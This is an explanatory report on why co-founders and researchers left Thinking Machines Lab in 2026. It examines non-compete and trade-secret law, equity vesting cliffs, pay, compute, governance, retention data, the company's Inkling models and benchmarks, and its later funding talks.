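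One exception lets owners who sell their share of a business promise the buyer not to compete with it. If Murati had sold Thinking Machines to Meta in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg could have asked her co-founders for that promise. Murati could not demand it as their employer.

Trade-secret law still binds people who leave. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A researcher who moves to OpenAI can use their general knowledge of reinforcement learning, but not a copy of Thinking Machines' unpublished training code. California courts expect evidence that the person has misused a secret or threatens to. Unlike courts in some other states, they reject the argument that anyone who takes a similar job will inevitably give secrets away.

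Executives owe their company loyalty while they work there. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), California's supreme court held a company president liable for secretly helping a competitor recruit his staff while he was still in office, though he could lawfully have planned his own exit. No claim of this kind over the January departures had become public by early December 2026.

Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and that Apple is suing OpenAI for allegedly using Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. Trade-secret suits like this one protect information but rarely stop someone from taking a new job, so a startup that wants to keep its researchers has to make staying more attractive than leaving.

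### Pay

The former OpenAI researcher who spoke to Kahn and Goldman thought money was the main reason for the January departures, and said OpenAI had tempted some people back with "insane packages". The article gives no figures for these offers.

By May 2026 Business Insider had better evidence from someone who had left Thinking Machines and compared notes with colleagues. The person said some offers to the founding team were worth hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and shares over several years, and added, "I got an opportunity that I couldn't turn down." Sam Agre, who runs a recruiting firm, found it so hard to lure away the company's ordinary employees that he was advertising $1.5 million in cash "and up" in his message subject lines. On its careers page, Thinking Machines advertised salaries of $350,000 to $475,000 a year for software engineers.

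A neolab can try to make up the difference with shares, but a dollar's worth of its shares is usually less useful to an employee than a dollar's worth of OpenAI's. Employees of a private company generally cannot sell their shares until the company lists on the stock market, is taken over or arranges a sale, and a neolab may be years away from any of these.

Employees' shares also rank behind the investors'. If a buyer had paid $2 billion for Thinking Machines after the seed round, investors with a standard liquidation preference could have taken all of it, leaving nothing for an employee who owned 0.5 per cent of the company. In a listing, investors' preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones, which removes this disadvantage.

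In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both discussing going public within a year or two. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited by Fortune (2026).

Anthropic listed first, on 19 November 2026, at $83 a share. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that its employees held about 1.8 billion options, or rights to buy shares at a fixed price, at an average price of $2.91. Someone with 100,000 options at that average had a paper profit of about $8 million at the listing price.

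OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. Investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Zoph and Metz had already left OpenAI by then, so if they returned in January for a quick listing, they did not stay for it.

Shares in these two companies have also attracted people from richer employers. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), current and former Google DeepMind staff cited the shares as one of several reasons for recent departures there, along with low morale and frustration over Google's position in the AI race.

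Pay is a good explanation for many of the moves to Meta and a reasonable one for the January group. But it does not explain why Murati's researchers all turned down Meta in the summer of 2025, including its disputed offer to Tulloch. By the winter, either the offers had improved or staying had become less attractive. High pay also did not keep people for long. Tulloch left Meta after 11 months and Zoph left OpenAI after five.

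There are no reports of what Anthropic offered Vallone or what OpenAI offered Weng. Both joined companies whose shares were rising quickly, but so did everyone else those companies hired in 2026, so this doesn't show that either of them moved for the money.

### The one-year cliff

Startup employees usually earn their shares over four years, a process called vesting. No shares vest during the first year, and then 25 per cent vest at once on a date called the cliff (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). The rest vest monthly.

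Business Insider reported in May 2026 that many of Thinking Machines' founding employees had reached their vesting cliffs that year. Four people familiar with the matter cited this and the large offers as reasons for the departures.

Suppose, for illustration, that an early researcher has a grant of 0.5 per cent of the company, worth $60 million at the seed round's $12 billion valuation. After a year, the researcher reaches the cliff and $15 million of that vests. A researcher who then leaves keeps the vested shares but gives up the remaining 0.375 per cent, which is worth $45 million at the $12 billion valuation and would be worth $187.5 million if the company reached the $50 billion valuation it was seeking in January.

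Now another laboratory offers a certain $90 million over the same three years. Assume that the unvested shares will be worth nothing if the company misses $50 billion, and ignore tax and dilution (the shrinking of each holding when a company issues new shares). If *p* is the chance of reaching $50 billion, staying is better on average only when:

*p* × $187.5 million > $90 million

So *p* has to be above 48 per cent. The answer changes with the assumptions:

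| Situation | Shares given up by leaving | Their value if the company succeeds | Chance of success needed to justify staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the cliff, hoping for $50 billion | 0.5% | $250 million | 36% |
| Just after the cliff, hoping for $50 billion | 0.375% | $187.5 million | 48% |
| Just after the cliff, hoping for $40 billion | 0.375% | $150 million | 60% |
| Just after the cliff, hoping for $50 billion, with $12 billion as the worst case | 0.375% | $187.5 million | 32% |

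The $40 billion row is close to what happened later. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Thinking Machines was in talks to raise money at a pre-money valuation of at least that much.

The last row shows that a researcher who thinks the company will at least hold its value needs far less optimism to justify staying than one who thinks it might collapse. If colleagues' resignations make a collapse seem more likely, they also make the outside offer look better.

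Many people would prefer a certain $90 million to a gamble with the same average value, so they would want better odds than the table gives. Axios reports that some researchers also worry that AI will automate their work and reduce their bargaining power. That gives them another reason to value money now over the promise of money in three years.

The cliff most strongly affects when people leave. In this example, the researcher earns $15 million at the seed valuation by staying for the last day before the cliff, but only $1.25 million by staying another month after it. Someone who has already decided to leave will therefore usually stay until the cliff and leave soon after.

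This fits Joshua Gross and Devendra Chaplot, who left in March 2026, about 13 months after the company introduced itself. It does not fit Tulloch, who left in October 2025, unless his terms were unusual. Weng stayed for months after her first year would have ended, and Vallone had worked at OpenAI for three years.

The January group is harder to judge. Thinking Machines had about 30 employees when it launched publicly in February 2025, so some of them may have completed their first year before 14 January and others soon after. Under standard terms, Zoph would have lost his whole grant if he was fired before reaching his vesting cliff, though co-founders often negotiate better terms.

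OpenAI had just stopped requiring new employees to work for a minimum period before any of their shares vested. It cut this period, known as a vesting cliff, from 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it in December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo told staff about the change a month before she announced the January hires. OpenAI wanted recruits to try risky ideas without worrying about being dismissed before they earned any shares, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Nusca (2025) in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*.

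Zoph left OpenAI after five months, so he would have earned no shares under the six-month rule. If the December policy change applied to his contract, he could keep about five months' worth.

By contrast, Dan Walter, a compensation consultant, told Business Insider that some of his colleagues now argue for lengthening the cliff from one year to five. That would keep early employees much longer, but a startup that imposed it would struggle to recruit them while OpenAI was granting shares from the first day. In March 2026, Thinking Machines advertised for someone to design a new system for awarding equity.

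### Computing power

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Kahn and Goldman suggest that neolabs may have trouble getting enough. The established laboratories buy so many that Nvidia gives them priority. But they need much of their capacity to serve customers, while a neolab with few customers can use most of its chips for research.

As an invented example, a large laboratory with 100,000 chips might reserve 60,000 for its customers and its next main model, leaving 40 for each of its 1,000 researchers. A neolab with 5,000 chips and 50 researchers could give each person 100. A researcher could therefore have more chips for everyday experiments at the smaller company but still be unable to run a test that needs 20,000 at once.

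Axios reports that top researchers say they care deeply about access to computing power. Wanting more of it is a plausible motive for leaving, especially for people who wanted to train a large model, but nobody is on record as having left Thinking Machines for that reason. Departures continued after Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a supply deal with Nvidia in March 2026, though the company did not expect to start using the new systems until early 2027.

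Moving to a larger company does not guarantee more computing power. OpenAI turned down Jerry Tworek's requests for it, although the company is one of the biggest buyers of chips in the world.

### Direction and control

Two days before the firing, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz reportedly met with Murati and complained about the company's direction, which is the strongest evidence that strategy mattered. Thinking Machines had not yet released a model of its own, so a post-training specialist like Zoph had little to work on except other companies' models.

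Kahn and Goldman's source thought the company had recently settled its product plans, but the three who left may still have been unhappy. If Murati ended the uncertainty by choosing a plan, anyone who wanted a different one would have had more reason to leave.

Direction explains less about the other departures. Gross left after helping build and release Tinker, and wrote warmly about the experience. Weng waited until Inkling was released. Tulloch announced his exit nine days after Tinker's launch, when the company finally had a product, but his "personal reasons" could include a disagreement over what to build next. Vallone's new job at Anthropic is close to her old one, so she was apparently not looking for a different kind of work.

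Some of the frustration may have been about who made the decisions. Murati reportedly held a majority on the board, so a co-founder who lost an argument had nobody to appeal to. That could explain why the three left soon after asking for Zoph to have the final say on technical matters.

None of the three who left for OpenAI has publicly cited Thinking Machines' voting terms, and they accepted less formal authority at OpenAI, where all three worked under Simo. Those who went to Meta chose a company whose founder also controls a majority of the votes. John Schulman has stayed at Thinking Machines under the same terms.

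A narrower and more convincing explanation is that Zoph and Metz may have been willing to work for a powerful chief executive, but not to be co-founders with so little say in the company's future. Weng had almost the opposite problem, because she wanted to be free of a co-founder's responsibilities.

### Did OpenAI want to hurt a rival?

The suggestion that Simo made the hires partly to damage Murati's fundraising has little support. Kahn and Goldman raise it twice, but both times they attribute it to the same former OpenAI researcher, and they don't indicate that this person heard it from Simo or anyone else involved in the hiring.

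The same source also spoke of "insane packages" and said the problems with product direction were over. Three of the main claims about the January departures therefore depend heavily on one anonymous person's knowledge and judgement.

The departures probably made it harder for Thinking Machines to raise money. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that investors had grown uneasy. But the company was already having trouble raising money, and the harm does not show that OpenAI intended it. Even if OpenAI did intend it, that would only explain why it was willing to offer so much, and the researchers would still have needed their own reasons to accept.

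### Retention at other laboratories

The newest figures by laboratory come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people at ten companies using public information compiled in August 2026. It counted researchers and advanced engineers but left out managers, executives and non-technical staff. Nolan, who had exclusive access to the analysis, notes that it may undercount these roles.

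The venture capital firm SignalFire published the main earlier figures on staff retention. Its retention rates measure the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. OODA Loop gives SignalFire's ratios of engineers hired to engineers lost.

| Laboratory | Hires per departure (Zeki, 2025) | Hires per departure (SignalFire, 2025) | Still there after two years (SignalFire) |
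|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2.68 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2.18 | 67% |
| Meta | 3 | 2.07 | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 1.17 (Google) | 78% |

The two compilers put Anthropic's hiring ratio at 22 and 2.68. This eightfold difference must come largely from whom they counted and when, and the ranking of the laboratories is more trustworthy than the ratios. Both firms also benefit from attention to their figures. Zeki's business is data of this kind, and SignalFire (2025) uses its report to promote Beacon AI, its platform for tracking 650 million professionals. SignalFire also invests in startups, so it may welcome evidence that a young company can keep its staff better than an old one.

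A company that is growing quickly will have a high ratio of hires to departures even if many people leave, so the ratio doesn't measure retention. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 97 per cent at OpenAI. If each company started a year with 100 such staff, Anthropic would need about 159 hires and 7 departures to match both its growth rate and its ratio, and OpenAI would need about 118 hires and 21 departures. OpenAI would then be losing people about three times as fast as Anthropic, though this estimate is rough because it combines long-run growth rates with ratios for a single year.

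SignalFire's retention rates are more direct evidence, but they cover people whose two years ended by early 2025, before Meta began making its largest offers. That may be why DeepMind's rate is so high. According to Zeki, DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures has fallen from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2.

Twenty-eight of Thinking Machines' 42 founding members (67 per cent) were still there at the end of July 2026, about 17 months after the company launched publicly. If people keep leaving at the same rate, a little over half will remain two years after the launch, a lower retention rate than any in the table. The comparison is harsh, though, because SignalFire counted employees of all kinds, while the founding team consisted of the people competitors most wanted to hire.

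### Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic

Safe Superintelligence, which had a much smaller staff than Thinking Machines, had a similar experience. Meta tried to buy it in the first half of 2025, but Ilya Sutskever refused. By July, Meta had hired Daniel Gross, Safe Superintelligence's chief executive and one of its three co-founders.

Sutskever's company had an unusually clear direction. It aimed to build safe superintelligence, and he had said that it might release no product until it made a fundamental breakthrough. Investors had valued it at $30 billion that March, more than twice what Thinking Machines reached in its seed round. Clearer plans and a higher valuation might have helped Murati, but Gross left Sutskever's company despite both. He left about a year after it was founded, which would fit a one-year vesting cliff, but the terms of his shares are not public.

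Anthropic was also a young laboratory without a product when it started in 2021, and it had lost none of its co-founders by 15 January 2026, according to Sources. A company in that position can therefore keep its founders, but in 2021 nobody was offering AI researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. By the summer of 2025, when Meta was making such offers, Anthropic's founders already held shares in a company worth $170 billion.

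It is therefore hard to tell how much of Anthropic's success comes from its mission and how much from its share price. OODA Loop reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said he would not match Meta's highest offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues. More recently, a source told Axios that he was worried about new recruits joining for the money.

Anthropic's listing will make these motives easier to tell apart, because employees who stayed only for the shares will have less reason to remain once they can sell them. Palazzolo raised the possibility of such departures in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day trading began. By 5 December 2026 the company had been public for just over two weeks, too short a time to know whether they would happen.

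## Was Thinking Machines Lab "imploding"?

It is unclear who first described Thinking Machines as "imploding" in January 2026. The best-known articles about the departures used other words. Kahn and Goldman wrote of a "wave of defections", and The Information called the departures an "exodus". eWEEK's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders* (2026) described the company as "hemorrhaging key leadership". Gizmodo blamed a rival for the damage, saying in its headline that Sam Altman was "tearing apart" the startup.

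Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, covered the departures in two short paragraphs of *AI 151 While Claude Coworks*. He thought outsiders could not tell whether Zoph was already leaving when Murati fired him or looked for a job only afterward. The technology writer M.G. Siegler was gloomier in *OpenAI Transfers Their Drama IP to Thinking Machines Lab*, where he wrote of an "extremely problematic narrative". Neither writer called it an implosion. The word may have come from social media, where it is harder to trace.

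Many people did expect the company to fail, whatever word they used for it, and there is now almost 11 months of evidence to test that prediction.

### The case in January

The departures "rattled" some of the company's investors, according to The Information. Murati was trying to raise new money at a $50 billion valuation. The Decoder calls this more than five times the previous valuation, but it is about four times the seed round's $12 billion valuation. The company had one product and no model of its own, though it planned to release its own models and a consumer voice assistant later in the year.

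Siegler thought the price was based on one small product, "promises and vibes", and a lot of talent from OpenAI. Now that half of the co-founders had left, he jokingly asked whether investors would get half off. The price did depend largely on the staff.

Replacing Zoph might not end the trouble. A source told WIRED, in *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*, that the changes followed a long internal discussion about "the product, the technology, and the future".

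WIRED and Alex Heath both compared the week to OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. Heath's title, *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, adapts a line that OpenAI's employees posted while demanding Altman's return.

The comparison with OpenAI is more encouraging for Thinking Machines' future than it sounds. Altman returned to OpenAI within five days, and the company went on to become far more valuable. But OpenAI already had ChatGPT and Microsoft's backing, while Thinking Machines had no popular product.

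Siegler guessed that Thinking Machines would either announce its fundraising soon, to counter the bad press, or be "hackquired", meaning that a large company would hire most of its staff and pay to license its technology without buying the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in 2024 for about $650 million. Siegler named Meta and Apple as companies that might make such a deal. He also disclosed that GV, a venture firm where he had been a partner, invested in Thinking Machines after he left.

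### Four predictions

"Imploding" is too vague to test, but a collapsing company should show at least some of the signs in this table.

| Prediction | What had happened by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff keep leaving and the company cannot replace them | A third of the founding team had left by July, but total staff grew by about half between January and May | Held in part |
| No product appears | The company released four models of its own | Failed |
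| Money dries up | Nvidia invested in March, and by September other investors were discussing a valuation of $40 billion or more | Failed so far; the outcome of the talks is unclear |
| A larger company takes it over | Thinking Machines was still independent | Open |

### Staff

ITWeb Brainstorm's *Will AI-flavoured startups turn sour?* (2025) put the staff at about 40 in the summer of 2025. The number grew to about 100 by January 2026 and more than 150 in May. Reporters had named at least seven people who left between January and May, so Murati must have hired nearly 60 in those four months. Candidates had read the headlines, and a company that looked doomed would have struggled to recruit so many.

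The losses among the early staff were still serious, and headcount cannot show whether the newcomers were as good as the people who left. A better test was whether the company could train a competitive model without Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz.

### Interaction models

By 13 May, Thinking Machines had announced a preview of what it calls interaction models, its first new technology since the departures. The host of Barely Possible's podcast *Thinking Machines Lab's new interaction model drop as top technical announcement* (2026) called them the most interesting technical announcement from a smaller lab in recent memory. Murati showed them at Bloomberg's conference on 4 June.

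With an ordinary chatbot, the user finishes a message and waits for a complete answer. The News International's *Former OpenAI CTO returns after 18 months with warning for AI industry* (2026) explains that interaction models drop this back-and-forth and instead process audio, text and visual input. Someone repairing a bicycle could, in principle, point a camera at the chain and talk while working, and the model could interrupt if a part was going on backwards. This is close to the collaborative, multimodal AI that Murati promised in February 2025.

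In late May the news outlet Puck quoted a person familiar with the company who said, "A lot of people are confused on if they have a plan." The same person thought the company would fall far below expectations if the work it had shown was more than a quarter of its research. The person also suggested that Thinking Machines might be a lab like Safe Superintelligence that might never have a product to sell. Puck doubted that Andreessen Horowitz had led such a large seed round to pay for research alone.

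This was a fair assessment at the time. After 15 months the company had Tinker, some published research and a preview. When it released its first model in July, it still described the interactive system as something it had "previewed", so the consumer voice assistant planned for 2026 has made the least visible progress of any part of its January programme.

### What "active" parameters are

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026, nearly seven weeks after Puck's article. The company trained it from scratch, as Wheatley notes, whereas Tinker had until then depended on other companies' models. Inkling accepts text, images and audio but produces only text, including computer code. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and modify it, including commercially.

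Inkling has 975 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It processes each token with only about 41 billion active parameters, or 4 per cent of the total.

It can do this because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router. The router scores every expert for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The next token may go to different experts, so a long document can draw on far more than 41 billion parameters. Despite the name, an expert rarely corresponds to a subject such as law or chemistry.

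This design saves computing power. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so Inkling needs about 82 billion operations per token. If it used all its parameters, it would need 1.95 trillion, about 24 times as many.

It does not save memory, because every expert has to be loaded in case the router selects it. At the usual two bytes per parameter, Inkling takes up 1.95 terabytes, which requires 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressed versions need less, but most people who download Inkling will still be unable to run it on their own machines, which gives them a reason to pay for Tinker.

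### How the company trained it

Thinking Machines Lab first trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, then on a wide range of tasks, including reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools. The company's *Inkling* (2026) explains that the researchers randomly varied the tools during training so that the model would not depend on a particular set.

A common rule of thumb gives the size of the first stage. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

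6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a cluster of 10,000 would finish training in about a month. At $2.50 per chip per hour, that would cost about $19 million. This excludes failed experiments, later training, data and salaries, which together may cost much more. Even so, the $2 billion seed round could comfortably pay for a model of this kind. In January the company was more likely to run short of people who knew how to train one than of money.

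Thinking Machines also built on two Chinese models. Inkling's architecture draws on DeepSeek-V3, and part of its later training used examples generated by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. An architecture specifies how the layers fit together but contains none of the numbers a model learns in training, so it is still accurate to say that Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch. Using Kimi's answers is a closer form of dependence, because Inkling learned some of its behaviour by imitating a competitor's model.

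Both Chinese models are openly available, and other laboratories build on published work too. Inkling is also not a plain copy. In *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka places it in the same size class as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but points out details he has seen less often. One is a short convolution in every block, a small filter that mixes each token with its near neighbours. Another is that Inkling tracks word order by learning an adjustment for the distance between two tokens, whereas many language models rotate each token's numbers by an angle that depends on its position.

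Outsiders know much less about the training data. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model's technical description "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs" and almost nothing of interest in the separate document on training data. This is disappointing because the company had promised to share its research.

### How good was Inkling?

The company concedes in its announcement that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) made this admission the headline. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the strategy as a bet that businesses care less about having the smartest general model than having one they can make their own.

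To demonstrate this, the company asked Inkling to fine-tune itself into a model that never uses the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training data and a test, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights. The result is neat, but a computer can instantly check for a missing letter, and it is much harder for a law firm to measure whether fine-tuning has improved a model's contract advice.

Another weakness of the bet is that if two models get the same extra training, the one that started out stronger will often stay ahead. Tinker's customers can also choose Chinese models, including versions of Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, so Inkling has to compete with them on its maker's own service. Thinking Machines gets paid whichever model customers choose, so Inkling's weaknesses are less dangerous to it than they would be to a company that sold only its own model.

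Inkling did well on Design Arena, where people compare two web applications without knowing which model built each one. It scored 1257, slightly ahead of Kimi K2.6 at 1249 but behind GLM 5.2 at 1275 and Claude Sonnet 5, which led the list at 1333. If these scores work like chess ratings, judges would prefer Claude's application to Inkling's about 61 per cent of the time and GLM's about 53 per cent of the time. Thinking Machines chose which results to display in its announcement, so this is probably one of Inkling's better results.

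On broader measures, reviewers ranked Inkling as the best open-weight model from outside China, ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra but behind several Chinese models. There was less Western competition than before. Wheatley observes that the West's open models had lagged far behind China's, and that the gap grew when Meta moved from its open Llama models to proprietary ones. The ranking was an achievement for a first model, but it did not put Thinking Machines level with OpenAI or Anthropic.

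### The models that followed

The company released Inkling Small on 31 July and Inkling 2 Small on 5 November. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored all three models on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one number, but it changed the index in between.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score on the summer index | Score on the November index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
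| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 41 | Not given |
| Inkling Small | 276 billion | 12 billion | 40 | 13 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | Not tested | 31 |

Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) puts the newer model 18 points above Inkling Small on the same index. Its score of 31 can't be compared directly with the earlier 40, because this index is harder.

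Inkling Small was impressive for its size, coming within a point of Inkling with less than a third of the parameters. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that it beat the larger model on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, by 89 per cent to 87. It was weaker on factual knowledge and on tasks that require many steps with tools.

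Inkling 2 Small improved most on that second weakness. Its score on AutomationBench, which tests such tasks, rose from 5 to 46 per cent. On a test of factual knowledge, it also gave far fewer wrong answers than Inkling Small, mainly because it declined to answer more often. Inkling Small attempted 77 of every 100 questions and got 32 right, while Inkling 2 Small attempted 53 and got 34 right.

These gains were expensive. Inkling 2 Small wrote about 150,000 tokens per task on the index, four times as many as its predecessor, and cost almost six times as much to run. Despite its name, it also has more than twice as many parameters as Inkling Small.

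Artificial Analysis ranked Inkling 2 Small level with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and ahead of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. It would become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once Thinking Machines Lab released the weights. At launch, customers could use it only through Tinker. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a plan to publish the weights the following week, after outside testers had finished checking the model's safety. The delay makes sense because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

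Inkling 2 Mini, which can run on a laptop, followed later in November. It is a "looped" transformer, which reuses the same layers several times to do more computation with fewer stored parameters. It rivals much larger models on tests of software engineering and tool use.

The co-founders who left in 2026 may deserve some credit for Inkling, but they had much less opportunity to contribute to the second generation. The large improvement between July and November is therefore the best evidence that the remaining staff and the newcomers could do the work without them.

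### Money after the seed round

On 10 March 2026, eight weeks after Murati fired Zoph, Nvidia announced that it was investing an undisclosed sum in Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines also agreed to deploy one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems over several years. Siegler's guess about a quick announcement was close, though this was a deal with an existing investor and not the $50 billion round.

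A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. The whole seed round would pay for less than 4 per cent of that. Thinking Machines could rent the capacity and add it in stages, but it would still need far more money than it had raised.

The agreement is therefore better evidence of ambition than of financial health. Nvidia also has an unusual interest in the company's survival, because some of the money it invests may come back as payment for chips. The return for an investor with nothing to sell to Thinking Machines would depend more on the company's success.

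Such an investor appeared later in the year. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was discussing a round of at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, and that Accel, an existing investor, might lead it. Dina reported in September that Nvidia would provide half of the money. If both reports are right, at least $500 million would still come from the company's chip supplier.

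Investors would not discuss a $40 billion valuation for a company they thought was collapsing. That valuation would be more than three times the value after the seed round. New investors putting in $1 billion would get about 2.4 per cent of the company, compared with about 17 per cent for the $2 billion invested in 2025.

Part of the increase in Thinking Machines' valuation probably reflects enthusiasm for AI companies in general, since OpenAI's valuation also rose, from $500 billion in October 2025 to $1.25 trillion in November 2026. Thinking Machines' figure is also a fifth below the $50 billion Murati wanted in January. The departures may have contributed to the lower valuation, but the company was already struggling to raise money before them, and companies often ask for more than they expect to get.

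It is unclear whether the round has closed, or on what terms. The reports describe talks, so the price or size could still change.

Thinking Machines can probably pay its staff for a long time without raising more money. If all 150 employees earned $475,000, the top salary it advertised for software engineers, salaries would total about $71 million a year. Computing costs far more, and the company expects to start using the Nvidia systems in early 2027. A failed funding round would do much more damage then than it would have done in January 2026.

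### A sale

No larger company had bought Thinking Machines by early December 2026. Murati had already turned down Meta and could use her board vote to refuse any other buyer. New investors would have little reason to invest at a $40 billion valuation and then push for a sale at a lower price.

Her vote cannot stop a rival from hiring her staff one at a time, as Meta had done. This is worse for the investors than the "hackquisition" Siegler imagined, because they get nothing when Meta hires a researcher directly, whereas the licence fee in a hackquisition can go towards repaying them.

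The prediction of a sale has no deadline, so the company's survival through 2026 cannot refute it. A takeover would become more likely if the funding talks failed and Thinking Machines could not afford the computing power it had agreed to deploy. Its own models would then make it more attractive to a buyer than it was in January, when it had little besides Tinker and its staff.
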